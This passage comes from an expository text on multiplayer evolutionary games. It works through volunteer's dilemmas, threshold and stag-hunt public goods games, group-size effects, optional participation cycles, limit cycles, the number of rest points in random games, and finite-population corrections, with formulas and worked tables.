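$$(1-x^*)^{n-1}=\frac{c}{b},\qquad x^*=1-\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)} .$$

The group fails if all n members stay out, which happens with probability

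$$(1-x^*)^n=\frac{c}{b}\,(1-x^*)=\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)} .$$

The middle expression shows why larger groups fail more often. The probability that a given player's n − 1 co-players all stay out is c/b for every group size. The group then fails if this player also stays out, which is more likely in a larger group. The probability of failure therefore rises towards c/b as n grows.

The next table uses c/b = 0.25. Its last two columns are for a version in which the volunteers split the cost equally.

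| Group size | Stable share of volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers | Stable share, cost divided | Chance that nobody volunteers, cost divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 6% | 0.86 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.46 | 18% | 0.42 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 21% | 0.22 | 8% |

Dividing the cost makes volunteering more common but doesn't change the signs of the gains. Peña and colleagues show that there is still a single stable mixture however the cost depends on the number of volunteers, as long as the cost is always positive and a lone volunteer still gains.

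When each volunteer bears the full cost c, the expected payoff at the stable share is b − c for every group size. A volunteer always earns b − c, and the others must earn the same on average. In a larger group, a smaller share of players volunteers, but the higher risk that nobody does exactly offsets the saving.

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm this theory's prediction that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but typically do not find that larger groups fail more often. The prediction about failure is sensitive to small errors in the predicted rate of volunteering. If people in a group of ten volunteered 20% of the time instead of the predicted 14%, the chance that nobody volunteered would fall from 21% to 11%, below the 18% predicted for a group of five.

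### Threshold games

Suppose now that the group needs at least θ contributors to get the benefit b, and that contributors pay c whether or not the group succeeds. A focal player is pivotal when exactly θ − 1 of her co-players contribute. The fallen tree is the case with n = 3 and θ = 2. In general, the gain function is

$$g(x)=b\binom{n-1}{\theta-1}x^{\theta-1}(1-x)^{n-\theta}-c .$$

Contributing spreads whenever the probability of being pivotal is greater than c/b. In models of voting, whether a vote is worth casting depends on the same probability.

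In a group of five that needs three contributors, with c/b = 0.2, exactly two of the four co-players contribute with probability $6x^2(1-x)^2$. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives $x(1-x)\approx 0.183$, with solutions x ≈ 0.24 and x ≈ 0.76. If fewer than 24% of the population contribute at the start, most groups are more than one contributor short, and contributing dies out. If more than 24% but not all contribute at the start, the share of contributors settles at 76%.

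The probability of being pivotal is highest, at 6/16 = 0.375, when half the population contributes. If c/b is above this value, contributing always has a lower expected payoff than not contributing, so it disappears from any mixed population.

Changing the number of contributors needed in this example moves both rest points.

| Contributors needed | Signs of the gains | Unstable share | Stable share | Contributing can persist if c/b is below |
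|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + − − − − | – | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | − + − − − | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.422 |
| 3 | − − + − − | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.375 |
| 4 | − − − + − | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.422 |
| 5 | − − − − + | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

A higher threshold supports more contributors at the stable point but makes that point harder to reach. If every group member is needed, nobody can free ride successfully, so a population of contributors is stable.

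Suppose contributors get a refund if the group misses its threshold, as in some economic models that Peña and colleagues discuss. A player who contributes when too few others do then loses nothing, so the gains in the example have the signs 0, 0, +, −, −. The signs change once instead of twice, and contributing spreads from any positive share. The stable share rises only from 0.76 to 0.77.

Peña and colleagues show that one repeated public goods game is equivalent to a threshold game in which the cost depends on the number of reciprocators. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue as long as at least θ members of the group contributed in the previous round, while defectors never contribute. A reciprocator is pivotal in the first round if exactly θ − 1 of her co-players are also reciprocators, because her contribution then keeps cooperation going in the later rounds.

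Suppose groups of five play this game with θ = 3, and each contribution costs 1 and adds 3 to the pot. Let T be the expected number of rounds after the first. The gain from being a reciprocator is −0.4 with fewer than two reciprocators among the co-players, 0.8T − 0.4 with exactly two, and −0.4(T + 1) with more. The gain function peaks at x = 0.4, where it equals about 0.205T − 0.4. Reciprocators can therefore persist only if T exceeds about 1.95. With T = 5, they settle at 61% of the population if they start above 16%.

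*Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) applies the idea of pivotal players to people who adjust their contributions to what others in the group do. A group produces its shared good if its average level of cooperation is above one half. Players with a "hump-shaped" strategy contribute more as others do, up to a point, and then contribute less. A group of only these players misses the threshold, but replacing one of them with an unconditional cooperator is enough to reach it. The unconditional cooperator has the same role as the single volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma, and the hump-shaped strategy and unconditional cooperation can coexist stably.

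### Stag hunts, synergy and discounting

In the two-player stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate. In 2009, Pacheco and colleagues published a version for many players that adds a threshold to the linear public goods game. If at least M group members contribute, the contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally; otherwise they are lost.

The gain from contributing is −c if the group would still miss the threshold. The contributor who completes the threshold makes all M contributions productive, so she gains $Mrc/n-c$. If the other players already meet the threshold, the gain is $rc/n-c$, as in the linear game. For a threshold between 2 and n − 1, the signs of the gain are −, +, − as the number of other contributors rises, if r lies between n/M and n. If r is above n, the signs are −, +, and both full contribution and full defection are stable.

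For groups of five with M = 3, the gain function is

$$g(x)=c\left[\frac{r}{5}\left(18x^2-32x^3+15x^4\right)-1\right].$$

The polynomial in the inner brackets peaks at x = 0.6, where it equals 1.512. Contributing can therefore persist if r is above about 3.31.

| Multiplier r | Linear public goods game | Stag hunt with M = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Contributing dies out | Contributing dies out |
| 4 | Contributing dies out | 82% contribute if more than 41% do at the start |
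| 6 | Everybody contributes, from any positive start | Everybody contributes if more than 29% do at the start |

The threshold helps contributors when r = 4, because losing one of three contributors eliminates the whole benefit. When r = 6, the threshold only hurts them, because even a lone contributor would have a net gain without it.

In the game that Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, introduced, the value of a contribution changes gradually. The first contribution adds rc to the pot, the second adds rcw, the third adds rcw², and so on. If w is below 1, each contribution adds less than the one before, which is called discounting. If w is above 1, each adds more, which is called synergy. The gains are $d_k=rcw^k/n-c$, and the binomial theorem gives a short formula for their average:

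$$g(x)=c\left[\frac{r}{n}\big(1+(w-1)x\big)^{n-1}-1\right].$$

The gains either rise or fall throughout, so there is at most one interior rest point. If it exists, it is

$$x^*=\frac{(n/r)^{1/(n-1)}-1}{w-1} .$$

The mixed equilibrium is stable under discounting and unstable under synergy. In groups of five with w = 0.8 and r = 7, for example, contributors settle at 40% of the population. With w = 1.2 and r = 4, they take over if they start above 29% and die out if they start below it, as in a two-player stag hunt. A stag hunt with a threshold can have a stable mixture as well as an unstable one, because the gain from contributing falls again once the group has passed the threshold.

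Hauert and colleagues also studied a version in which contributors and free riders receive different benefits, with factors w and v. Peña and colleagues proved that this game has at most two interior rest points for any group size, although Hauert and colleagues had thought it could have up to n − 1. The difference between successive gains is proportional to $w^{k+1}-v^k$, which changes sign at most once as k rises, so the gains have at most one peak or trough and cross zero at most twice.

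### The effect of group size

In many games, the gains from switching strategy depend on how many others contribute but not directly on group size. One example is a threshold game in which everybody receives the full benefit b, however many people share it. For all games with this property, Peña and Nöldeke (2018) proved in *Group size effects in social evolution* that as groups grow, the share of contributors falls at both stable and unstable interior rest points, as long as the number of these points stays the same.

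To see why, write $g_n$ for the gain function in groups of n, and add one person to the group. With probability x the newcomer contributes, which changes the focal player's gain from $d_k$ to $d_{k+1}$, a step of $\Delta_k$. Averaging this change over the original co-players gives

$$g_{n+1}(x)-g_n(x)=x\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Delta_k\binom{n-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-1-k}=\frac{x}{n}\,g'_{n+1}(x).$$

The last step uses the formula for the slope of the gain function. At a stable rest point for groups of n + 1, $g_{n+1}$ is zero and its slope is negative, so $g_n$ must be positive. Contributing would therefore still be spreading in the smaller groups at this state, and it would come to rest at a higher share. At an unstable rest point the slope is positive, so $g_n$ is negative. Contributing would still be declining in the smaller groups, where it needs a higher starting share to spread.

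The game that needs three contributors, with c/b = 0.2, shows both effects.

| Group size | Unstable share | Stable share | Chance of success at the stable share | Expected payoff at the stable share, as a fraction of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 91% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 77% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 70% | 0.67 |

Contributing can get started more easily in larger groups because, even when contributors are rare, a group is more likely to include the two co-players that a third contributor needs. Once contributing is established, however, more people free ride in larger groups. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that when the threshold is above one, the chance of success and the expected payoff at the best symmetric equilibrium both decline with group size.

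That state can also disappear in larger groups. Peña and Nöldeke give an example in which a group needs four contributors and c/b is about 0.36. The highest probability of being pivotal is 0.42 in a group of five but 0.35 in a group of six, so contributing can persist only in the smaller group. They prove that adding a member never increases the number of interior rest points in games of this kind, so the opposite can't happen.

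If a group divides a fixed benefit among its members, each member's reward also shrinks as the group grows. Peña and Nöldeke show that this strengthens the decline in the stable share of contributors but can reverse the effect on the unstable share, which contributors must start above to persist. Suppose three contributors are needed, contributing costs 1, and the group grows from four to five. If the total benefit is 20, the unstable share falls from 31% to 29%. If the total benefit is 14, it rises from 40% to 42%, because the smaller reward outweighs the better chance of finding enough contributors.

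These results keep the number of contributors needed fixed. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) studies a game, the "shirker's dilemma", that instead fixes the number of people who may fail to contribute. In one example, a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored security instructions, so a larger organisation needs more employees to follow them.

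The identity above still applies if strategy A means shirking, since the gain from shirking depends only on how many others shirk. The share of shirkers at both interior rest points therefore falls as groups grow. Suppose a group can tolerate one shirker and the cost of contributing is a fifth of the benefit.

| Group size | Stable share of contributors | Starting share of contributors needed | Expected payoff at the stable share, as a fraction of the benefit |
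|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

A larger group has a higher rate of contribution at the stable point, but a lower payoff, and a much smaller range of starting mixtures leads there. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke prove that these three effects hold in general, as long as the cost is low enough for contributing to persist. In the limit of very large groups and sufficiently low costs, nearly everybody contributes at the stable point, but almost any starting mixture leads to full shirking. Whether a larger group is more likely to succeed depends on the cost. A high rate of contribution at equilibrium is therefore not enough evidence that large groups help cooperation.

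Group size can have yet another effect under synergy, where additional contributors keep raising the value of further contributions. With r = 4 and w = 1.2, the formula for the rest point gives these results:

| Group size | Starting share of contributors needed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Any positive share |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 17% |

In small groups, a lone contributor gets back at least what she contributes. As groups grow, sharing the pot at first makes contributing harder to establish, but in still larger groups the synergy outweighs this effect. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports the same sequence, in which increasing group size first favours cooperation, then suppresses it and finally favours it again. The recovery in the table depends on synergy continuing without limit. In a group of 100, the last contribution would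 be worth about 70 million times as much as the first. If returns eventually diminished, the recovery could be weaker or absent.

*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) expresses these results as limits on r. A population of defectors resists contributors if r is below n, and a population of contributors resists defectors if r is above $n/w^{n-1}$. Under synergy, both populations are stable when r lies between these limits. For w = 1.2, the range is about 2.4 to 5 in groups of five and about 1.9 to 10 in groups of ten, so a population's history affects the outcome over a wider range of r in the larger groups. Under discounting, n is the lower limit, and contributors and defectors coexist when r lies between the two.

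## Games with three or more strategies

With two strategies, a population can only move back and forth along a line, so the sign of the payoff difference on each side of a rest point shows whether that point is stable. With three strategies, the population state is a point in a triangle, and the population can circle a rest point as well as move towards it or away from it, so the signs of the payoff differences are no longer enough to determine the outcome. Take a pairwise Rock-Paper-Scissors game in which the payoff is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Whether the payoff for a win is 1.1, 1 or 0.9, the strategies rank in the same order against each opponent. But the population spirals in to the equal mixture at 1.1, circles it at 1, and spirals away from it at 0.9.

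Counting sign changes doesn't work either, because it requires a single ordered sequence of payoff differences. Two-strategy games have one, running from $d_0$ to $d_{n-1}$. With three strategies, each co-player composition has two payoff differences, and the compositions have no natural order.

### The number of interior rest points

At an interior rest point, all m strategies are present and earn the same expected payoff. This gives m − 1 equations, $\pi_1=\pi_m$ to $\pi_{m-1}=\pi_m$. Both sides of each equation are polynomials of degree at most n − 1 in the shares. With three strategies, each of the two equations describes a curve in the triangle, and the interior rest points are where the curves cross.

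In a two-player game the curves are straight lines, which cross once at most unless they coincide. The same is true with more strategies, because a system of linear equations has one isolated solution at most. For larger groups, the limit comes from Bézout's theorem of 1779, which says that the number of isolated common solutions of several polynomial equations is at most the product of their degrees. An n-player game with m strategies therefore has at most

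$$(n-1)^{m-1}$$

isolated interior rest points. The word "isolated" excludes games such as the linear public goods game with r = n, where every state is a rest point. Gokhale and Traulsen gave this bound in 2010. Han, Traulsen and Gokhale (2012), in *On equilibrium properties of evolutionary multi-player games with random payoff matrices*, proved it formally and showed how to construct games that reach it.

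Their construction makes each payoff difference a product of simple factors. Suppose that in groups of three, strategy C always earns nothing. A player using A earns −4 if neither co-player uses A, 11 if one does, and −24 if both do. With a share x of A players, her expected payoff is

$$-4(1-x)^2+22x(1-x)-24x^2=-50(x-0.2)(x-0.4).$$

A's expected payoff is zero when 20% or 40% of the population uses A. If B's payoffs depend on the number of co-players who use B in the same way that A's depend on the number who use A, the game has four interior rest points.

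| Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Stable |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Attracts from some directions, repels in others |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Attracts from some directions, repels in others |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Repels in all directions |

When a strategy's share is near 0.4, its payoff falls as it becomes more common, so small deviations shrink, but near 0.2 its payoff rises with its share, so deviations grow.

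With four players and three strategies the maximum is nine, and Gokhale and Traulsen show a game in which two cubic curves cross nine times. The construction above also gives such a game if A and B each earn 18, −92, 398 and −1512 when zero, one, two and three co-players make the same choice. Each strategy's payoff is then zero when its own share is 10%, 20% or 30%, and four of the nine rest points are stable. A biologist who found all three types coexisting in such a population could not infer their proportions from the payoffs alone, because the proportions would depend on the population's history. Gokhale and Traulsen raise this point about three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, one that makes a toxin, one that resists it and one that is sensitive to it. Researchers have modelled the strains' competition as a two-player game, which allows only one isolated mixture of all three.

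A population that lacks some strategies plays a smaller game with its own rest points. Han and colleagues add up the limits for the full game and all these smaller games, and find at most $(n^m-1)/(n-1)$ isolated rest points in total. For pairs this is $2^m-1$, which matches a limit that Feldman and Karlin conjectured in population genetics and Altenberg proved in 2010.

### The optional public goods game

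In the linear public goods game, contributing dies out whenever the multiplier r is below the group size n. In *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) added a third strategy, staying out of the game. They took the idea from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which a hunter can leave the party and catch a hare alone.

From time to time, n individuals are invited to play. Contributors accept and pay 1 into the pot, free riders accept but pay nothing, and loners decline and get a fixed payoff σ. The pot is multiplied by r, and the S players who accepted share it equally. If only one person accepts, she also gets σ. The payoff σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so loners earn more than players in a group of only free riders but less than players in a group of only contributors.

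Let x, y and z be the shares of contributors, free riders and loners. A focal player who accepts has n − 1 invited co-players, each of whom accepts with probability 1 − z. Her game therefore has S participants with probability

$$\binom{n-1}{S-1}(1-z)^{S-1}z^{n-S}.$$

Each of the other S − 1 participants is a contributor with probability $f=x/(x+y)$. If the focal player is a free rider, she gets $r(S-1)f/S$ on average, or $rf(1-1/S)$. To average this over S, we need the average of 1/S, which we can call h(z). Since $\frac{1}{S}\binom{n-1}{S-1}=\frac{1}{n}\binom{n}{S}$, the binomial theorem gives

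$$h(z)=\frac{1-z^n}{n(1-z)},\qquad \pi_D=\sigma z^{n-1}+rf\,\big(1-h(z)\big).$$

The term $\sigma z^{n-1}$ covers the case in which nobody else accepts.

A contributor pays 1 and gets r/S of it back, so contributing changes her payoff by r/S − 1 if at least one other person takes part. Averaging this over S gives

$$\pi_C-\pi_D=r\,h(z)-1-(r-1)z^{n-1}.$$

The difference depends on the share of loners, but not on their payoff or on how many participants contribute. The next table shows how the difference arises when n = 5 and r = 3.

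| Participants, focal player included | Gain from contributing | Probability if 20% are loners | Probability if 80% are loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.410 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 0.026 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.410 | 0.026 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 0.410 | 0.002 |
| Average gain | | −0.25 | +0.20 |

When most people stay out, the few who take part usually play in pairs. A contributor in a pair gets back 1.5 for the 1 she puts in, so she gains from contributing no matter what her partner does.

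A free rider still earns more than a contributor in the same game. Suppose that half the participants contribute and all games have two players. Two contributors earn 2 each, two free riders earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the contributor earns 0.5 and the free rider 1.5. Contributors average 1.25 and free riders 0.75, because half of the contributors are paired with another contributor and share a pot twice as large as a mixed pair's. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group is reversed in the overall averages. The paper illustrates the paradox with r = 5 and two groups of ten, one with eight contributors and the other with two. Random sampling would not produce the reversal with these values of r and group size,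 because contributors would always earn 0.5 less than free riders on average, as in the earlier example with groups of ten.

The sign argument for two strategies still works for comparing contributors with free riders, because $\pi_C-\pi_D$ is a binomial average of the gains 0, r/2 − 1, r/3 − 1, …, r/n − 1. If r is between 2 and n, the gains change sign once, from positive to negative, so contributors and free riders earn the same at exactly one share of loners, $\hat z$. If r is 2 or less, no gain is positive, and free riders always do better.

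At an interior rest point, participants must also earn as much as loners. In a game with at least two participants, each contribution creates a net surplus of r − 1, so the average participant earns (r − 1)f. This equals σ when $f=\sigma/(r-1)$, which is always between 0 and 1. The condition for an interior rest point is therefore r > 2, for any group size above r.

### Why the population keeps cycling

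The replicator equation for this game takes a simple form if we follow the share of loners z and the fraction f of participants who contribute:

$$\dot f=f(1-f)(\pi_C-\pi_D),\qquad \dot z=z(1-z)(1-z^{n-1})\,[\sigma-(r-1)f].$$

Whether f rises or falls depends only on z, and whether z rises or falls depends only on f. When there are many loners, games are small and contributors increase relative to free riders. Once enough participants contribute, taking part pays better than staying out, and the number of loners falls. Games then become larger, which favours free riders, and once free riders are common enough, the number of loners rises again.

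This explains why the population goes round, but not why it returns exactly to its starting point. For that we divide one equation by the other and collect the terms in f on one side and those in z on the other:

$$\frac{\sigma-(r-1)f}{f(1-f)}\,df=\frac{\pi_C-\pi_D}{z(1-z)(1-z^{n-1})}\,dz.$$

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays constant along every path,

$$H=\sigma\ln f+(r-1-\sigma)\ln(1-f)+G(z),$$

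where G(z) is minus the integral of the right-hand side. The terms in f are largest at f = σ/(r − 1), and G is largest at $\hat z$. If we think of H as the height of a landscape over the triangle, it forms a hill with a single peak at the interior rest point, and the height falls without limit towards the edges. A population always stays at the same height, so it follows a closed loop round the hill. If a disturbance moves it to another height, it stays on the new loop.

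If r is 2 or less, free riders always increase relative to contributors. In a population that starts with all three strategies, nearly everybody eventually stays out, perhaps after a short burst of contributions.

The interior rest point moves in an unexpected direction as r increases. For n = 5 and σ = 1, it has these shares:

| Multiplier r | Contributors | Free riders | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
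| 2.5 | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% |

Raising r makes contributions more valuable and brings in more participants, but mostly free riders, because a small fraction of contributors is then enough to make taking part as good as staying out. Hauert and colleagues prove that on every loop, the time average of f is also σ/(r − 1), and the time average of each strategy's payoff is σ, so in the long run nobody does better than if the public good did not exist. The average share of loners, however, depends on the loop. In their numerical calculations, it was higher on wider loops, which pass close to the state where everybody stays out and change is very slow.

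The closed loops depend on the replicator equation. Other updating rules leave the interior rest point in the same place but can change its stability, according to EvoLudo, a website with tutorials on evolutionary games. For example, the point becomes stable if people switch to the best reply to the current population. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an experiment that Semmann and colleagues published in 2003 confirmed the oscillations. This result supports the cyclic advantage among the three strategies. Distinguishing closed loops from oscillations that slowly grow or fade would take a long series of observations.

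The assumptions about loners matter too. If σ were negative, free riders who met only each other would earn more than loners, so nobody would have a reason to leave. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024) varies what non-participants receive and lets them affect the public good directly. It concludes that the option to stay out sustains cooperation only under narrow conditions.

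### Limit cycles

The loops in the optional game fill the whole interior of the triangle, and a population follows whichever one it starts on. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths next to it, so nearby populations spiral towards it or away from it. A stable limit cycle produces oscillations whose size does not depend on the starting point.

Zeeman proved that two-player games with three strategies have no limit cycles. *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) notes that Rock-Paper-Scissors in a single population generally has only two robust long-term outcomes. The population either settles at the interior rest point or approaches the edges of the triangle. In the second case, nearly everybody plays Rock for a while, then Paper, then Scissors, and each phase lasts longer than the one before. Closed loops appear only at the borderline between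 these outcomes, and Han and colleagues point out that randomly chosen payoffs have probability zero of falling on it.

Griffin and Wu (2023) showed numerically, in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, that three-player payoffs make limit cycles possible. In their model, individuals play ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors in pairs and also meet in groups of three. In their main example, a loss in a pair gives a payoff of −1 and a win gives w. Encounters in groups of three add the following payoffs for a Rock player, with corresponding payoffs for the other two strategies.

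| Co-players | Additional payoff to Rock |
|---|---|
| Two Rocks | 0 |
| Rock and Paper | −0.5 |
| Two Papers | −1 |
| Rock and Scissors | 0.25w |
| Two Scissors | 2w |
| Paper and Scissors | 0 |

Comparing the dynamics near the centre of the triangle with those near its edges shows where the cycle comes from. By Griffin and Wu's stability condition, the equal mixture attracts nearby populations if w is above 8/13, or about 0.615. When nearly everybody plays Rock, a rare Paper player earns w in pairs and 2w in groups of three, so the share of Paper grows at a rate of 3w. A rare Scissors player loses 1 in each, so the share of Scissors shrinks at a rate of 2. The same rates apply at the other two corners. The edges therefore attract nearby populations if 3w is less than 2, or w is below 2/3, because a population near the edges then loses more of its rarest strategy in each circuit of the triangle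 than it regains.

For w between 0.615 and 0.667, both the centre and the edges attract. A closed path must separate the populations that end at the centre from those that end at the edges, and this path is the limit cycle that Griffin and Wu found at w ≈ 0.625. When individuals meet only in pairs, the centre attracts if w is above 1 and the edges attract if w is below 1, so no value of w makes both attract, and there is no limit cycle.

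This cycle is unstable, so a population would not stay on it. It separates starting points that lead towards the centre from those that lead towards the edges, much as the unstable rest point separates starting points in a threshold game with two strategies. Three-player games can also have stable limit cycles. Changing the sign of every payoff changes the sign of every $\pi_i-\bar\pi$, so the population follows the same paths in the opposite direction. In the reversed game, populations move away from both the centre and the edges, towards the cycle between them. Griffin and Wu used this reversal to locate the cycle numerically, because simulated populations then approach it.

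Pairwise games can also produce such oscillations. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) finds stable limit cycles in pairwise rock-paper-scissors when some individuals change strategy at random. Regular cycles in a population are therefore not enough to show that its members interact in groups.

With four or more strategies, even two-player games can have limit cycles and chaos. The replicator equation cannot produce chaos with three strategies, whatever the group size, because its paths lie in a triangle and cannot cross.

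### Payoffs drawn at random

If we don't know the payoffs of a game, we can ask how many rest points a typical game has. Han and colleagues draw all the payoffs independently from the same distribution and count the interior rest points.

With three players and two strategies, the interior rest points are the positive solutions of

$$d_2z^2+2d_1z+d_0=0,$$

where z is now the ratio of A players to B players. There are two solutions if $d_0$ and $d_2$ have the same sign, $d_1$ has the opposite sign, and $d_1^2>d_0d_2$. Each gain is the difference between two payoffs from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The signs are therefore right with probability 1/4.

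The probability that $d_1$ is also large enough depends on the distribution. Suppose that each payoff is uniform between 0 and 1. The size of a gain then exceeds a given value s with probability $(1-s)^2$. Setting $s=\sqrt{d_0d_2}$ and averaging over $d_0$ and $d_2$ gives

$$1-2\left(\tfrac{8}{15}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac{122}{225},$$

where 8/15 is the average square root of a gain's size and 1/3 is its average size. Multiplying by 1/4 gives 61/450, or about 13.6%. With normally distributed payoffs, the probability is 13.4%. If the gains themselves are uniform, it is 5/36, or 13.9%. Han and colleagues also tried more unusual distributions and found no substantially different values.

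Duong, Tran and Han (2018), in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria*, derived a formula for the probability of each number of rest points in games with two strategies. For normally distributed payoffs, it gives these results:

| Group size | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 3 | 36.6% | 50% | 13.4% | – |
| 4 | 27.7% | 48.3% | 22.3% | 1.7% |

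The formula's integrals require a lot of computation in larger groups, but the signs of the gains give simple limits. A game can have the maximum of n − 1 interior rest points only if its gains alternate in sign, which has probability $1/2^{n-1}$. In groups of ten, fewer than 0.2% of random games meet this condition.

### Random polynomials

The average number of rest points is easier to find than the full distribution. In a game with two strategies, the rest points are the positive roots of a polynomial whose coefficients are the gains multiplied by binomial coefficients. If the gains are random, this is a random polynomial, and mathematicians have studied the roots of such polynomials since the 1930s. Duong and Han (2014), in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, used their methods to calculate the average without solving any equations.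 For independent, normally distributed gains with mean zero and equal variances, the expected number of interior rest points is

$$E=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\frac1t\,\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{t\,M'(t)}{M(t)}\right)}\,dt,\qquad M(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^2t^{2k}.$$

Here M(t) is proportional to the variance of the polynomial's value at t. For two players, $M(t)=1+t^2$ and the formula reduces to $\frac1\pi\int_0^\infty\frac{dt}{1+t^2}=\frac12$, as in the table above.

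A similar formula with more variables covers games with more strategies. The next table gives the expected numbers, with the maximum $(n-1)^{m-1}$ in brackets.

| Group size | Two strategies | Three strategies | Four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 (1) | 0.25 (1) | 0.125 (1) |
| 3 | 0.77 (2) | 0.57 (4) | 0.41 (8) |
| 4 | 0.98 (3) | 0.92 (9) | 0.84 (27) |
| 5 | 1.16 (4) | 1.29 (16) | 1.39 (64) |
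| 10 | 1.84 (9) | 3.27 (81) | 5.66 (729) |

When players interact in pairs, each additional strategy halves the chance of an interior rest point. The equations for such a point are linear and nearly always have one solution, but with $m$ strategies that solution lies inside the simplex only if $m$ random quantities all have the same sign, which has probability $2^{1-m}$. In groups of five or more players, however, additional strategies raise the expected number of interior rest points.

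The formula behind the figures for three and four strategies in groups of three or more assumes that payoff differences such as $\pi_A-\pi_C$ and $\pi_B-\pi_C$ are independent. This rarely holds, because both differences contain the payoffs to C. Duong and Han acknowledge this and report that their results are close to those of earlier simulations, which did not need the assumption. In one such simulation, Gokhale and Traulsen found two or more interior rest points in about 24% of games with four players and three strategies.

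For games with two strategies, the growth with group size is known precisely. Duong and Han (2015), in *Analysis of the expected density of internal equilibria*, showed that the expected number grows roughly as the square root of n − 1. Can, Duong and Pham (2020), in *On the expected number of real roots of random polynomials*, proved that for large groups it is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{2}}.$$

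With 101 players, this is about 7 rest points out of a possible 100. The growth depends on the binomial coefficients, which come from random sampling. If the polynomial's coefficients were the gains alone, the number of roots would grow only as the logarithm of n.

Duong and Han's formula also shows that, in groups of ten, rest points are about twice as dense near shares of 0 and 1 as near one half. On average, half of the rest points are stable. Han and colleagues explain that changing the sign of every gain leaves the rest points where they are but switches which ones are stable, and that both versions of the game are equally likely.

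These averages are a baseline for a game when we know only its number of players and strategies. They are a poor guide to a particular game, even a typical one. Four-player games with two strategies have 0.98 interior rest points on average, but more than a quarter have none and almost as many have two or more. With three strategies, we also can't tell from the number of rest points whether the population settles at one of them or keeps cycling.

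Another problem is that real payoffs are rarely independent of one another. A helper's payoff with four other helpers is usually similar to her payoff with five, so the gains from switching tend to change gradually and seldom change sign. The gains change sign 4.5 times on average in a random game with ten players, but at most twice in the public goods games described earlier.

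## What changes when the sampling assumptions fail

When an assumption behind the expected-payoff formula fails, we can often correct the formula by changing only the probabilities of the co-player compositions. In the linear public goods game, for example, with random groups of n drawn from an infinite population, contributing spreads whenever the multiplier r is above n. Each failed assumption shifts this threshold by an amount we can calculate.

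### Finite populations

In a population of N individuals, nobody can be her own co-player, and nobody can fill two places in the same group. Suppose j individuals use A. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, give the probabilities that exactly k of the n − 1 co-players use A:

$$P_A(k)=\frac{\binom{j-1}{k}\binom{N-j}{n-1-k}}{\binom{N-1}{n-1}},\qquad P_B(k)=\frac{\binom{j}{k}\binom{N-j-1}{n-1-k}}{\binom{N-1}{n-1}}.$$

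These hypergeometric distributions apply to a focal A player ($P_A$) and a focal B player ($P_B$). They differ because a focal A player has one fewer A player among its potential co-players. If 10 of 20 individuals contribute, a contributor in a group of five has four contributing co-players with probability 0.033, and a free rider does with probability 0.054. The binomial formula gives 0.063 for both.

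In the linear public goods game, only the average number of contributing co-players matters. It is $(n-1)(j-1)/(N-1)$ for a contributor and $(n-1)j/(N-1)$ for a free rider. If each contribution costs c, the difference in their payoffs is

$$\pi_A-\pi_B=\frac{rc}{n}\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)-c ,$$

so contributing does better only if

$$r>\frac{n(N-1)}{N-n}.$$

| Population size (N) | Multiplier needed in groups of five |
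|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 6.33 |
| 100 | 5.21 |
| Infinite | 5.00 |

With r = 6 and N = 20, a contributor gets back 1.2 for every 1 she pays, so she would lose money by stopping. Free riders still earn slightly more than contributors, so selection favours them. This happens because a contribution also benefits the other members of her group, who make up a noticeable share of her competitors in a small population. If the whole population forms a single group, a contributor earns c less than a free rider, whatever the multiplier.

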